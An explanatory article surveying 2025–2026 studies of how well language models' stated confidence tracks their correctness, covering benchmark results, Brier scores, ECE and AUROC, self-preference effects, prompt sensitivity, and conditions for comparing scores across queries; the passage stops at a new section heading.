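All of those models are now obsolete. For the *Confidence Bench* test, ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 new multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could train on them. Fifty describe a physical scene, such as someone turning a mug upside down on a table when the mug contains a marble and has a hole in the bottom. Fifty need arithmetic in which one rounding slip leads to a plausible wrong option, and fifty ask for a particular word in a well-known book. The other fifty ask about things that only someone who was there could know, like the colour of a kiosk on a certain Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026. Each model answered all the questions three times. One volunteer answered them once, with internet access and a minute per question.

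A model that always stated its own accuracy $a$ as its confidence would have a Brier score of $a(1-a)$. The table includes this figure, calculated from each accuracy, because a model whose confidence is informative should score lower.

| | Right | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its own accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
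| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5 High | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.183 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.131 | 0.201 | 0.091 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.208 | 0.083 |
| GPT-5 Low | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.188 | 0.078 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 | 0.096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 | 0.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.207 | 0.110 |
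| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Five models scored worse than the random-guessing baseline of 0.1875. A model that is right 75% of the time and always states 75 also scores 0.1875, so this result is less bad than it sounds. By the table's yardstick, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored better by varying their confidence than they would have by always stating the same number. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have scored about the same either way, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored better with a single number. Flash-Lite stated a confidence either near 25 or between 80 and 100 for nearly all its answers, and was badly overconfident about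 physical scenes and book passages.

By the same measure, the volunteer's confidence improved on a constant by about 0.10, more than any model's did. But this was one person, and the internet must have helped with the book questions. The volunteer's reported accuracies on the four kinds of question (88%, 92%, 56% and 28%) average 66%, not 70.5%, so at least one of these figures is wrong.

On the unknowable questions, the better models stated 25, as if guessing at random, but they were right far more often than one time in four, presumably because some options were more plausible than others. This kind of underconfidence does little harm, but it shows that a model can earn much of a good score on this test by stating a high number for arithmetic questions and 25 for unknowable ones. Telling right answers from wrong ones within a single kind of question is harder, and the overall scores don't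 measure it separately.

### Confidence changes less than difficulty

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 somewhat older models on six sets of questions, with a preregistered analysis plan. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, and these large errors partly cancel in the average. Psychologists have documented the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the *hard-easy effect*.

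The team built a test in which only the difficulty changes. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. American life tables give the true probability for any guess. For a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% on average when the true figure was 9.6%. For 20 years, they stated 80.5% when the true figure was 92.0%.

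So stated confidence rose by 46 points while the true probability rose by 82. A straight line through these two results relates stated confidence $c$ to the true probability $a$, both in percent:

$$c \approx 29 + 0.56\,a \qquad\text{so}\qquad c - a \approx 29 - 0.44\,a$$

Overconfidence, $c-a$, is largest when the chance of being right is small, falls to zero when that chance is about 66%, and is negative above that. Any confidence score that only partly reflects difficulty will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, even without a special bias towards high confidence. Michael and colleagues favour this explanation, although they think models also fail to detect gaps in their knowledge.

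The results of four of the models show how differently this plays out. Each cell gives the percentage right, then the average stated confidence.

| Questions | OpenAI o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, law school admission test | 97 / 82 | 97 / 98 | 45 / 71 | 36 / 86 |
| True or false, general knowledge | 86 / 83 | 85 / 99 | 84 / 92 | 85 / 93 |
| School science | 98 / 83 | 98 / 95 | 97 / 92 | 97 / 92 |
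| Reading, college admission test | 98 / 76 | 99 / 93 | 99 / 83 | 93 / 79 |

GPT-4o was more confident about logic, where it got about a third of the questions right, than about reading passages, where it got 93% right. OpenAI's o3 was underconfident on every question set. It stated a confidence of about 82 on three of them, though its accuracy on those ranged from 86% to 98%. The logic figures come from 86 of the original 230 questions, because the team kept only those for which every model gave a usable reply.

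Newer models show the same thing. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six leading models on questions about a folder of financial documents, and five of them on reading values off charts. On the charts, GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence averaged 97.9, and 97.1% of its answers were correct. When the folder held only the relevant documents, its stated confidence averaged 98.5, but 82.9% of its answers were correct. Its stated confidence was at least 90 on all 123 answers in that condition.

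Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its scores more widely, and they were closer to its actual accuracy. The answers it scored 90 or above had an average confidence of 94.5, and 94.8% of them were right. When the folder also contained irrelevant material, the average confidence in this group was 93.5, and 88.9% were right. But only about 65% of the answers it scored 80 to 89 were right, with or without the irrelevant material.

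These results come from a company's own small test, which asked 41 questions three times each. The automatic grader also rejected some correct answers because of their format, which made every model look more overconfident than it was. With the full folder, 72% of the answers graded wrong across the six models had a stated confidence of 80 or more. A provisional rescoring after human review lowered that share to about half.

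Stated confidence fails most clearly on questions at the limit of what models can do. Scale AI's leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam* reports a calibration error, computed from the models' stated confidence with the root-mean-square variant of ECE. In February 2026, the error was 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which answered 45.9% of the questions correctly. It would have been 54% if the model had stated 100 every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did better relative to its accuracy, with an error of 46%, compared with about 66% if it had always stated 100. The same two models led *Confidence Bench* with an ECE below 0.09, and the difference between the formulas is too small to explain the gap. Some of the apparent overconfidence may come from errors in the answer key, since FutureHouse estimated that around 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers could be incorrect.

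### Predicting success before the attempt

A model can also state how likely it is to succeed at a task before trying it. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. The model then spent up to three weeks on them, with access to the literature and parallel copies of itself. The team formalized the solutions in the proof checker Lean.

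An audit left 87 conjectures that were clearly stated and still open when the model made its forecasts. The model's stated probabilities of solving them averaged 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions, but it found nine. That is a remarkable mathematical result, but the forecasts were poorly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.351 and an ECE of 0.513. Stating 10% for every problem would have improved the Brier score to about 0.09.

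| Stated chance | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0% |

Some of the overconfidence comes from how the list was made. The model picked problems that it rated at 50% or higher, so if its ratings are noisy, the list will include many problems it overrated and leave out any it underrated to below 50%. This selection is unlikely to explain a sixfold error, though. Khaitan and colleagues report that the model repeatedly treated a plausible reduction of the problem as a full proof.

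The model's forecasts were more useful for ranking problems than as probabilities of success. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70, and the AUROC was 0.714. With only nine successes, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.1, and several of the successes share a method, so the true value could be close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Errors are smaller on more ordinary tasks. In *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026), GPT-5.5 judged which of 46 command-line tasks were feasible, with a Brier score of 0.186 and an ECE of 0.192, so its confidence was still typically off by almost twenty percentage points.

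### Reasoning, size and model family

The best evidence that reasoning helps comes from the life expectancy test. Michael and colleagues compared five models marketed as reasoning models with six ordinary chat models. ECE averaged 0.037 for the first group and 0.150 for the second. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94 and 0.48 respectively. The stated confidence of Claude Haiku 3, a small chat model, hardly changed when the margin shrank from 20 years to one.

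The reasoning models may have been helped by memorized values from the life tables, which are public. A check of their written reasoning found strong signs of specific table values in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of o3's. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed such signs in only one of 751 responses and still had an ECE of 0.040, so memorization doesn't fully explain the good calibration. Reasoning also doesn't guarantee good calibration on other tasks, since Sonnet 3.7 stated 81% confidence on the logic questions but was right 42% of the time.

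Giving the same model more reasoning has a modest effect on its Brier score. In *Confidence Bench*, GPT-5 scored 0.141, 0.117 and 0.121 with Low, Standard and High reasoning. Going from Low to Standard seems to help, but the difference between Standard and High is smaller than the variation between runs.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that larger models are better calibrated, and within each generation of Claude and Gemini the larger one did have the lower Brier score. Their own results contain an exception, because GPT-5 Mini and Nano, which are smaller models, both scored better than GPT-5 Low. Refusals may explain some of this. Nano failed to give a usable answer 18.7% of the time, mostly on the book questions, where models often cited copyright, and so avoided some confident mistakes. In the life expectancy test, the version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters had a higher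 ECE than the one with 8 billion (0.185 against 0.142).

The mismatch between stated confidence and correctness is clearer in very small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) asked Gemma 3 4B 1,000 trivia questions. The model stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of the questions but answered 57.2% correctly. Its stated confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.701 for a measure of how spread out its probabilities were for the first token of its reply.

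In mathematics, the stated confidence of some cheap commercial models is not much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) reports its AUROC on three sets of mathematics problems as 0.557 for Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched off, 0.584 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.638 for GPT-5 mini and 0.686 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A model that always states 100 has a Brier score and an ECE that both equal its share of wrong answers. Gemini's were both 0.150, and DeepSeek's were 0.137 and 0.136. These models must have stated something close to 100 nearly every time, which may explain their low AUROC.

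Model families also differ in ways that neither size nor release date explains. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports results for four models on three groups of tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an ECE of 0.025, 0.059 and 0.075, while Gemini 3.5 Flash had 0.076, 0.222 and 0.159, and the large open model Qwen3.5 397B had 0.087, 0.256 and 0.316. Sonnet's stated confidence was therefore closer to its actual accuracy, but the three models differed much less in how well their confidence ranked correct answers above incorrect ones. AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.85 for Sonnet, from 0.66 to 0.81 for Gemini and from 0.67 to 0.81 for Qwen.

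In *Confidence Bench*, the Brier scores of Claude models also improved, from 0.191 for Opus 4.1 to 0.149 for Opus 4.5 and 0.103 for Opus 4.6. Google's 3.1 generation included one of the best models and the worst model. A newer model can also answer more often when it is unsure. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, so it gives more correct and more incorrect answers.

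### The comparison with token probabilities

Whether stated confidence or token probability is the better guide turns out to depend on where in a prompt the researcher reads the token probability. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions, which makes 20 combinations. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed. For an answer of $n$ tokens, they defined the token score as the geometric mean of the token probabilities,

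$$c_{\text{token}} = \Bigl(\prod_{t=1}^{n} P(a_t \mid \text{prompt},\, a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})\Bigr)^{1/n}$$

so that long answers don't score lower merely for being long. The formula includes the prompt, and a researcher can compute it for the same answer after any prompt at all. Kim and Kang compared the prompt that had actually produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and its probability, with the bare question.

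After the bare question, the token score averaged 0.149 and had an AUROC of 0.568. After the original prompt, it averaged 0.732 and had an AUROC of 0.757. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 throughout, so it ranked the answers better than the first token score and worse than the second. The preferred signal changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only cases where the statistical uncertainty was small enough to be sure. It also changed in 8 under ECE.

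Most of the change came from adding a plain request for a short answer, with no mention of confidence, which moved the AUROC advantage of stated confidence from 0.153 to −0.019. The most natural explanation seems to be that a chat model may answer a bare question with a full sentence, so it gives little probability to a one-word reply, even one it would readily give if asked to be brief. However, Kim and Kang don't attribute the change to any single part of the prompt.

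When deciding whether to trust a model's answer, the relevant confidence measure is the one taken in the prompt that produced the answer. In that prompt, token probability ranked these small models' answers slightly better than stated confidence did, which agrees with Kumaran's commitment study for models that answer directly. The same pattern of shifts appeared in four larger models with up to 72 billion parameters. Kim and Kang did not test commercial models or models that reason before answering.

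Michael and colleagues found that after GPT-4o and two Llama models wrote out their reasoning, the models' stated confidence was slightly better calibrated than their token probabilities in most cases. But this is a weak test, because token probabilities read after the reasoning reflect little of the doubt in it.

Calibration is an even less stable basis for choosing between the two readings. In Kim and Kang's study, the token score was mostly too low after the bare question and always too high after the original prompt, so which reading had the lower ECE depended largely on how many questions the model got right. The small models' stated confidence was still poorly calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.433.

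### Whose answer it is

Stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. A chat model's input is divided into turns, each marked as the user's or the model's. The researchers took MMLU questions and placed one of the four options either in the model's turn, as though it had given that answer, or in the user's. They then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct.

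When the answer appeared as the model's own, stated confidence was 18.1 percentage points higher on average. The increase was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 for Qwen3 30B. When the models chose from seven phrases ranging from "very low" to "very high" instead of giving a percentage, the average increase was 26.8 points. The researchers suggest presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model for its confidence. This lowered ECE for the percentages by 0.179 on average.

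That improvement probably overstates the benefit in normal use. The models rated all four options for every question, so three quarters of the rated answers were wrong, and anything that lowers confidence overall will look good on such a set. A model that rates only the answer it chose is right much more often. If it is already underconfident, as o3 was on most of its questions, lowering its confidence would make its calibration worse. Lowering every score by a similar amount would also not improve the ranking.

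Kim and Kang did not tell the models who had written each answer, and found a weaker preference for their own answers. On questions that a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 4.4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer. The models' scores also separated correct supplied answers poorly from wrong ones. The correct answer received only 5.6 points more than a plausible wrong one, and the two received the same number in 46% of the pairs. Wording had a larger effect. Two accepted spellings of the same correct trivia answer differed by 11.4 points on average, with the higher score going to the spelling that the models themselves would more often have used.

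Larger models can also be poorly calibrated. In one test by Michael and colleagues, a model saw a short passage, a question and an answer described as its own earlier reply. About half of the answers were fabricated, yet Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 95.7% confidence. In contrast, o3 averaged 53.8% and had an ECE of only 0.02.

### Where the numbers are usable

The stated confidence of a strong recent model that reasons before it answers can reasonably be read as a probability when questions are short, have a definite answer, and are neither trivial for the model nor far beyond it. In the tests above, this holds for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5, whose stated confidence is typically off by up to about ten points. It may also hold for Fable 5, but the evidence is thinner.

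Confidence scores are reliable for ranking answers in more settings than they are as estimates of accuracy. A model that is twenty points too confident can still rank its doubtful answers last often enough to save a reviewer some time. The ranking stops being useful when the model gives nearly the same score to every answer, as Gemma 3 4B did on trivia and several cheap models did on mathematics.

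Stated confidence fails to track correctness on expert questions that the model mostly gets wrong, on forecasts of success in research, and on answers that someone else has supplied, at least with small models. Users cannot easily tell when they have reached such a question, because the model's confidence doesn't drop. When the folder held only the relevant financial documents, a confidence threshold of 90 would have let through every answer GPT-5.6 Sol gave, including the 17% marked wrong. The same threshold would probably have sent a large share of o3's reading answers to a human, although 98% of them were right.

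## When scores from separate queries are comparable

Suppose a model answers 100 history questions and 100 chemistry questions, and states a confidence of 80 every time. It gets 95 of the history answers and 65 of the chemistry answers right. That is 160 of 200, or 80%, so the scores are perfectly calibrated overall and the ECE is 0. But they are not comparable across the two subjects, because a score of 80 goes with a 5% chance of error in history and 35% in chemistry.

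If someone accepts every answer with a confidence of 80 or above, they accept all 200 and get 40 wrong ones, as expected, but 35 of the 40 are about chemistry. If each right answer earns them €1 and each wrong one costs them €4, an answer with an 80% chance of being right breaks even on average. The history answers earn €95 and lose €20, a gain of €75. The chemistry answers earn €65 and lose €140, a loss of €75. Accepting only the history answers would have kept the gain, but no threshold can separate them from the chemistry answers, because all 200 have a confidence of 80. A chemist who used the model only for chemistry would take the whole loss.

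The perfect calibration also depends on the mix of questions. If four fifths of them were about chemistry, the same model would get only 71% of the answers right and its ECE would be 0.09.

### Three conditions

Scores from separate queries are fully comparable if they meet three conditions: equal meaning, correct order and stability.

*Equal meaning* is the condition that fails in the example. Among answers with a score $s$, the share that is right should be the same for every kind of question $k$:

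$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{score} = s,\ \text{kind} = k) = P(\text{right} \mid \text{score} = s)$$

For a score of 80, the left side is 0.95 for history and 0.65 for chemistry, and the right side is 0.80. A single correction applied to every 80 can't remove this difference between the subjects, but a separate correction for each subject could.

Scores can be comparable across queries without being calibrated. If the answers a model scored at 80 were right 60% of the time in every subject, a user could learn that 80 means 60% and apply that to any subject. Scores are also guaranteed to be comparable if they are calibrated within each kind of question, but not if they are only calibrated over all the questions together.

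Whether a score meets the condition depends on what counts as a kind. If every answer were its own kind, a score could meet the condition only if the answers that received it were all right or all wrong. The kinds therefore have to be groups that a user can recognise without knowing the answer, such as answers to questions on one subject or in one language. They also have to be large. With 64 chemistry answers at a score of 80, the share that is right has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Checking ten subjects at ten scores with similar precision would take about 6,400 answers already marked right or wrong.

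*Correct order* means that a higher score goes with a higher chance of being right, across questions and between different answers to one question. Equal meaning doesn't guarantee this, since a model's 60s could be right 80% of the time in every subject and its 80s only 70% of the time. Nor does pooled calibration. If the model in the example stated 78 for history and 80 for chemistry, it would rank the two subjects in the wrong order, but ECE computed with both scores in one group would still be only 0.01.

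*Stability* means that the same content gets the same score whatever surrounds it. For a question and answer $x$ and any two surroundings $u$ and $v$,

$$\text{score}(x, u) = \text{score}(x, v)$$

or at least nearly so. The surroundings include the wording of the request and any other material in the prompt.

A model's confidence scores can be stable across prompts without meaning the same thing across queries. If a model gives every answer a score of 80, whatever the prompt, its scores are perfectly stable, but its answers could still be correct 95% of the time in history and 65% in chemistry.

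A score can also have equal meaning without being stable. Suppose a model gives 40 answers in each subject, which fall into four batches of ten, and a user asks for the confidence in two different ways. The results are the same in both subjects:

| Batch | Right | Score with wording 1 | Score with wording 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 90 | 90 |
| B | 8 of 10 | 90 | 50 |
| C | 8 of 10 | 50 | 90 |
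| D | 2 of 10 | 50 | 50 |

With either wording, 18 of the 20 answers scored 90 are right, and 10 of the 20 scored 50 are right. The scores are perfectly calibrated in both subjects, so they have equal meaning. Yet changing the wording moves the scores of half the answers by 40 points. Equal meaning depends only on averages over many answers, which can stay the same while individual scores change.

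### Right and wrong answers to one question

The order of scores within one question matters when someone has to pick one of several candidate answers. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) studies this through majority voting, in which a model solves the same problem several times and the most common answer wins. The model also rated each solution, and higher-rated solutions got more weight in the vote. This weighting can help only if right and wrong solutions to the same problem get different ratings.

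Their thought experiment shows how a well-calibrated score can fail to improve a vote among several answers to the same question. A model gets 95% of the easy questions right and 5% of the hard ones. It gives every answer to an easy question a confidence of 95 and every answer to a hard one a confidence of 5. These scores are perfectly calibrated and, with equal numbers of easy and hard questions, have an AUROC of 0.95. But all the answers to any one question carry the same weight, so the vote has the same result as it would without the scores.

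To measure what the vote needs, the team defined *within-question discrimination* (WQD). For each question $q$, take the set of right answers $R_q^+$ and the set of wrong answers $R_q^-$, form every pair of one right and one wrong answer, and count how often the right one has the higher confidence $c$:

$$\text{WQD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_q \sum_{a \in R_q^+} \sum_{a' \in R_q^-} \bigl[c(a) > c(a')\bigr], \qquad N = \sum_q |R_q^+|\,|R_q^-|$$

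The bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. This is essentially AUROC with both answers in each pair drawn from the same question. Questions that the model always gets right, or always gets wrong, contribute no pairs. With 30 answers per question, a question with 15 right and 15 wrong answers contributes 225 pairs, and one with a 29 to 1 split contributes 29, so the result mostly reflects questions where the split is fairly even.

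The team tested nine open models with 2 to 123 billion parameters on mathematics, reasoning puzzles and general knowledge. They compared two forms of stated confidence with two measures based on token probabilities. The simplest form of stated confidence asks the model to write a 0 or a 1. P(True), one of the token-probability measures, uses the same request but takes the probability the model gives to the 1 instead of the digit it writes. The "Answers saved" column gives the saving from weighted voting with ten answers, compared with the number of answers an ordinary vote needs for the same accuracy.

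| Confidence measure | WQD | Answers saved | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 52.2% | 10% | 0.005 | 0.187 |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 56.1% | 30% | 0.046 | 0.173 |
| Probability of the whole response | 59.0% | 31% | 0.090 | 0.192 |
| P(True) | 62.3% | 46% | 0.030 | 0.182 |

Stated confidence had the best ECE when given as 0 or 1 and the best Brier score when given from 0 to 100, though the 0 to 100 form had a worse ECE than P(True). But it was the worst measure at separating right answers from wrong ones to the same question. The near-zero ECE of the 0 or 1 form is also weaker evidence of calibration than it looks, because the team first adjusted every measure with one fitted parameter. This adjustment can change a "1" to roughly the share of answers scored "1" that are right. If a model writes "1" nearly every time, the adjustment alone removes most of the calibration error.

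Ties seem to count as half in the reported WQD figures, although the printed formula gives them no credit. Under that formula, a score with only two values would probably fall far below 50% because it produces so many ties. If ties do count as half, the written digit's 52.2% is hardly better than a coin toss. Using the probability behind the same digit raises the figure to 62.3%, so the probability contains some information about which answer was right that is lost in the digit. Even P(True) was too weak to use alone, since picking the most confident of ten answers gave an accuracy 4.5% lower than an ordinary majority vote.

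A second 2025 study, *B-score* by Vo, Taesiri and colleagues, suggests why stated confidence does so badly here. They asked GPT-4o the same question 30 times in separate conversations and requested a confidence from 0 to 1 after each answer. The scores were "nearly constant across different answer choices" and varied mainly with how hard the question was, which is close to the easy and hard model in the thought experiment.

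This evidence is weaker than it sounds, though. The test had only 36 questions, and half of them asked for a preference or a random choice, such as a digit between 0 and 9. No answer to those is more correct than another, so it is reasonable to give every answer the same score. Another nine were so easy that the models almost always answered correctly. That leaves nine hard questions, such as the 50th decimal digit of pi, on which a good confidence score should have differed between answers.

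The supplied-answer test by Kim and Kang is larger and supports the same conclusion. The correct answer scored higher than the plausible wrong one in only 32% of pairs, tied with it in 46%, and scored lower in 22%. Counting each tie as half a win gives 55%, almost the same as the 56.1% that Taubenfeld and colleagues found for scores from 0 to 100, using different models and a different method.

The models took some account of the answer, since their average confidence fell to 18% when Kim and Kang supplied the answer to an unrelated question. So they could recognise an answer of the wrong type, but they had trouble with the sort of mistake a model would make. In *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), a small Qwen model's confidence fell when its own wrong answer was replaced with another plausible wrong answer. As with Kumaran's results on commitment, a difference in score between two answers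 to one question may therefore reflect which one the model prefers.

### Asking again in other words

Scores can vary even when the prompt doesn't change, because models usually pick their tokens with some randomness. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) had models rate their confidence repeatedly on the same question. For a Claude model, the ratings had an average standard deviation of 2.1 points on MMLU-Pro and 12.7 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The difference between two single ratings then has a standard deviation of about 3 points on MMLU-Pro and 18 on GPQA, so a ten-point gap between two answers would be large on MMLU-Pro but could easily be noise on GPQA.

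Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested what happens when the wording does change. They compared ten confidence measures, including stated confidence, on 11 models and 1,000 questions from each of four sets. Their framework has three measures, none of which needs an answer key:

- *Robustness* is the consistency of the score when the prompt changes but the answer keeps its meaning. The team wrote ten versions of the instruction to answer, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and took 1 minus the average standard deviation of the scores.
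- *Stability* in their sense is narrower than the condition above. The prompt stays fixed, the model gives ten answers, and GPT-4o groups them by meaning. The measure is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the scores within the largest group.
- *Sensitivity* is the extent to which the score changes with the meaning of the answer. It compares the average difference in score between the largest and the smallest group with the average difference inside the largest group.

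Stated confidence hardly changed when the wording did, with robustness of 0.98 or 0.99 on every set of questions and stability between 0.98 and 1.00. It also hardly changed when the meaning of the answer did, so sensitivity was only 0.03 to 0.08.

Robustness was high partly because of the study's design. The team reworded the instruction to answer, then asked for the confidence in a separate step with the same words each time, so if the answer stayed the same, the model saw almost the same text when it rated itself. When the team reworded the confidence request instead, robustness fell from 0.986 to 0.913, which means that the scores for one answer had a standard deviation of nearly nine points. The reworded requests asked for a "probability", a "confidence" or a "certainty", used different numerical scales, or offered phrases such as "almost certain", which the researchers converted to numbers.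 Some of the variation comes from that conversion, since "almost certain" counts as 95 even if the model would have written 100. But a user who compares scores from two prompts with different confidence requests still faces this variation.

An average can also hide extreme cases. Xia and colleagues report a case in which a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters correctly named titanium as the element with the symbol Ti. Over the ten wordings of the instruction, it stated a confidence of 1 five times and 0 five times. If confidence varied this much on 4% of questions and not at all on the rest, robustness would still be 0.98.

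Stability in the sense used by Xia and colleagues seems to conflict with Kim and Kang's finding that scores for two accepted spellings of a correct answer differed by 11.4 points. This is probably because Xia and colleagues compared answers that the model had produced itself, many of which would have had the same or nearly the same wording, while the less common spellings in Kim and Kang's test came from a list. Scores may be stable across a model's own phrasings but much less stable across phrasings from other sources.

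Low sensitivity is sometimes appropriate, because if a model gives two different wrong answers, both should get a low score. Sensitivity should be higher when one group in a pair is right and the other wrong than when both are right or both are wrong. For stated confidence, it was almost the same, at 0.089 when one was right and the other wrong and 0.084 when both were right or both wrong. For P(True), it was 0.347 and 0.231 respectively.

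High sensitivity isn't always good either, because the measure ignores the direction of the change. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters was asked which type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle. It gave the wrong answer, "convex", a stated confidence of 1 and the right answer, "concave", a 0, which counts as a perfect sensitivity of 1. Sensitivity can also be relatively high for a score that is randomly 0 or 1, where only the odds depend on the difficulty of the question. In a simulation in the same paper, such a score had a sensitivity of 0.18, more than twice that of stated confidence on any of the four sets.

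One of the ten measures in the study is a real counterpart to the easy and hard model. It is a classifier that reads the language model's activations at the end of the question, before there is any answer, so its sensitivity is necessarily zero. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, it still had an AUROC of 0.82 and an ECE of 0.08, both far better than stated confidence. A measure can therefore do well on the usual tests by recognising which questions are hard, even if it cannot tell two answers to the same question apart.

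The results for stated confidence on the four sets, averaged over the models, also bear on equal meaning:

| Questions | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (school science) | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Natural Questions (web searches) | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| PopQA (facts, many of them obscure) | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

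ECE combines all the scores on a set, so these figures don't directly show how often answers scored 90 were right. But an average gap of 61 points on PopQA is only possible if the models gave high scores to many wrong answers, and their accuracy there was almost 50 points lower than on SciQ. Answers scored 90 were therefore almost certainly right far more often on SciQ than on PopQA. Robustness and AUROC were nearly identical on the two sets, so neither measure would have revealed this difference to a user who applied one threshold to both.

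## What worked examples in the prompt do to stated confidence

A user who finds that a 90 is more reliable on school science than on obscure facts could try to fix this in the prompt, by adding worked examples taken from the model's earlier answers. This needs no training and no access to the model's weights. How much it can achieve depends on what the model can learn from the examples about its own answers. (Scored reference examples for graders serve a different purpose.)

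### What a model could learn from examples

Suppose the prompt contains ten past answers, six of them right. The model might learn how to use the scale, such as that 35 is an acceptable reply and what sort of answer should get that score. It might learn how often it is right overall, here 60% of the time. Or, if three of the four wrong answers were about dates, it might learn which kinds of questions it tends to get wrong.

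Examples that show a model only its overall accuracy affect its scores differently from examples that also show which kinds of question it tends to get wrong. Suppose a model answers twenty new questions. It gives ten answers a confidence of 95% and gets seven of them right, and it gives the other ten 85% and gets five right. Its average confidence is 90% and its accuracy is 60%. If the examples show only that it is right 60% of the time, it might lower every score by 30 points. If they also show that it is bad at dates, it might give 20% to all six of its answers about dates, five of which are wrong.

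| Scores | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 95 and 85 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| All lowered by 30 points, to 65 and 55 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| The same, but 20 for the six answers about dates | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Lowering all the scores removes most of the calibration error but leaves AUROC where it was. This is true of any correction $g$ that keeps the scores in order, because AUROC depends only on which of two answers has the higher score, and

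$$g(p_{\text{right}}) > g(p_{\text{wrong}}) \quad\text{exactly when}\quad p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}$$

An order-preserving correction also leaves tied scores tied, so it can't make scores mean the same thing across subjects if they didn't already, as with the history and chemistry answers that all scored 80. Knowing which questions the model gets wrong can make scores comparable in this way, and in the last row of the table it improves both AUROC and the Brier score. ECE gets worse in that row because the remaining answers are now right more often than their scores of 65 and 55 suggest, but a further order-preserving correction could fix that.

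Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, provide a real case. They asked Qwen3-8B how likely it was to answer each trivia question correctly, then fitted a correction to its scores using questions with known results. ECE fell from 0.276 to 0.028. The rank correlation between the scores and the model's actual success rates went from 0.320 to 0.319. (The tiny change is possible because this kind of correction can merge neighbouring scores into one.)

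Learning to use the scale could improve the order of the scores by breaking ties, which no correction of the finished scores can do. A model that writes 95 on half of its answers may have information that some are less likely to be right, and an example with a 70 might lead it to write 70 for those. Because that information would already be in the model, a rise in AUROC shows that the scores now separate right answers from wrong ones better, but not that the model learned about its errors from the examples.

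### Fifty sums for GPT-3

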